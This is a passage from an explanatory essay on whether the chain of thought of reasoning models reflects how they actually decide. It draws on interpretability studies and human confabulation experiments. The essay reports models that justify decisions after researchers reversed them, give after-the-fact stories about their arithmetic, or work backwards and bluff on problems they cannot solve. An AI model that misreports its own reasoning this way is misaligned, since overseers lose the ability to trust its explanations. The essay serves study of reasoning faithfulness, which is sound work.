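The researchers warn that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. The examples show that a model can reason both forwards and backwards, but they don't show how often it does either.

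### Decisions before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to use a tool, such as a search engine. A simple classifier could often predict the decision from the model's internal state before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing that state towards the opposite decision changed the outcome in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often contained reasons for the new decision.

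A classifier on its own would be weaker evidence. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that an internal state may reveal only the word that the model is about to write. In one set of chains, a classifier did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the final answer first appeared in the conclusion, but scored 0.857 out of 1 just before it. This objection doesn't apply to Esakkiraja and colleagues' main result, because they changed the state before the reasoning began and the decision changed with it. But deciding whether to use a tool is a choice of action, and a model might make that choice early even if it works out the answer to a mathematics problem step by step.

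Internal states can also predict mistakes. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a classifier that read only the state at the first step ranked a chain that would succeed above one that would fail in about 79% of comparisons. The model may have detected an error, or only recognised a hard question. The paper concludes that the signal helps to diagnose errors but doesn't control them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites research in which scientists copied an internal state from a chain into another run of the model. This could recover the right answer even when the original chain had ended in a wrong one, so a network can hold a better answer than the one it gives.

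### Stockings and photographs

People also misreport why they chose something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as the reason. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and others asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Models did much the same when they justified a decision after researchers had reversed it.

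These experiments are consistent with people sometimes reasoning their way to an answer. The shoppers had no argument to work through, but someone who multiplies 347 by 28 on paper depends on what they write. A chain of thought is more like this written working than the shoppers' explanations, because it comes before the answer and the network takes it as input. Haiku's story about carrying the one came after the answer and is much more like the shoppers' explanations.

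### Whether the model chose the argument

Models don't need to write out any reasoning to select an answer or a word, as Haiku showed when it chose "Austin" and when it chose a rhyme. When a model does write out its reasoning, some of the steps usually help to select the answer, but a hint or a bias towards answering "no" may also influence it.

A model can follow its written steps without checking them, so showing that it follows them isn't enough to show **selection by soundness**. The test by Zhao and colleagues gives a step a high score if the model trusts an altered number in it and answers wrongly, but a low score if the model notices the error and ignores it. A better experiment would compare changes that make an argument invalid with changes that only reword it. The best evidence so far is the square root example, in which a wrong suggestion didn't change the model's calculation.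 The cosine and Putnam examples suggest that models work backwards or bluff mainly when they can't solve the problem, but this is a guess from a few examples in older models.

**Choice for a reason** requires that the premises lead the model to its conclusion. The Dallas experiment comes close to showing this for one small inference, since replacing Texas with California changed the model's answer to California's capital. In Anscombe's terms, Texas was the model's reason for answering "Austin", or one of them, while 0.8 was not its reason for answering 4. A philosopher who agrees with Boghossian will still ask whether the model took the premises to support the conclusion, which experiments of this kind can't show.

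In a proof, the working is the answer, so a model that writes a new proof is not much like a pupil who copies a number and invents the working. Even if the model behind the unit distance proof had decided early to look for a counterexample, it still had to find steps that led to one.
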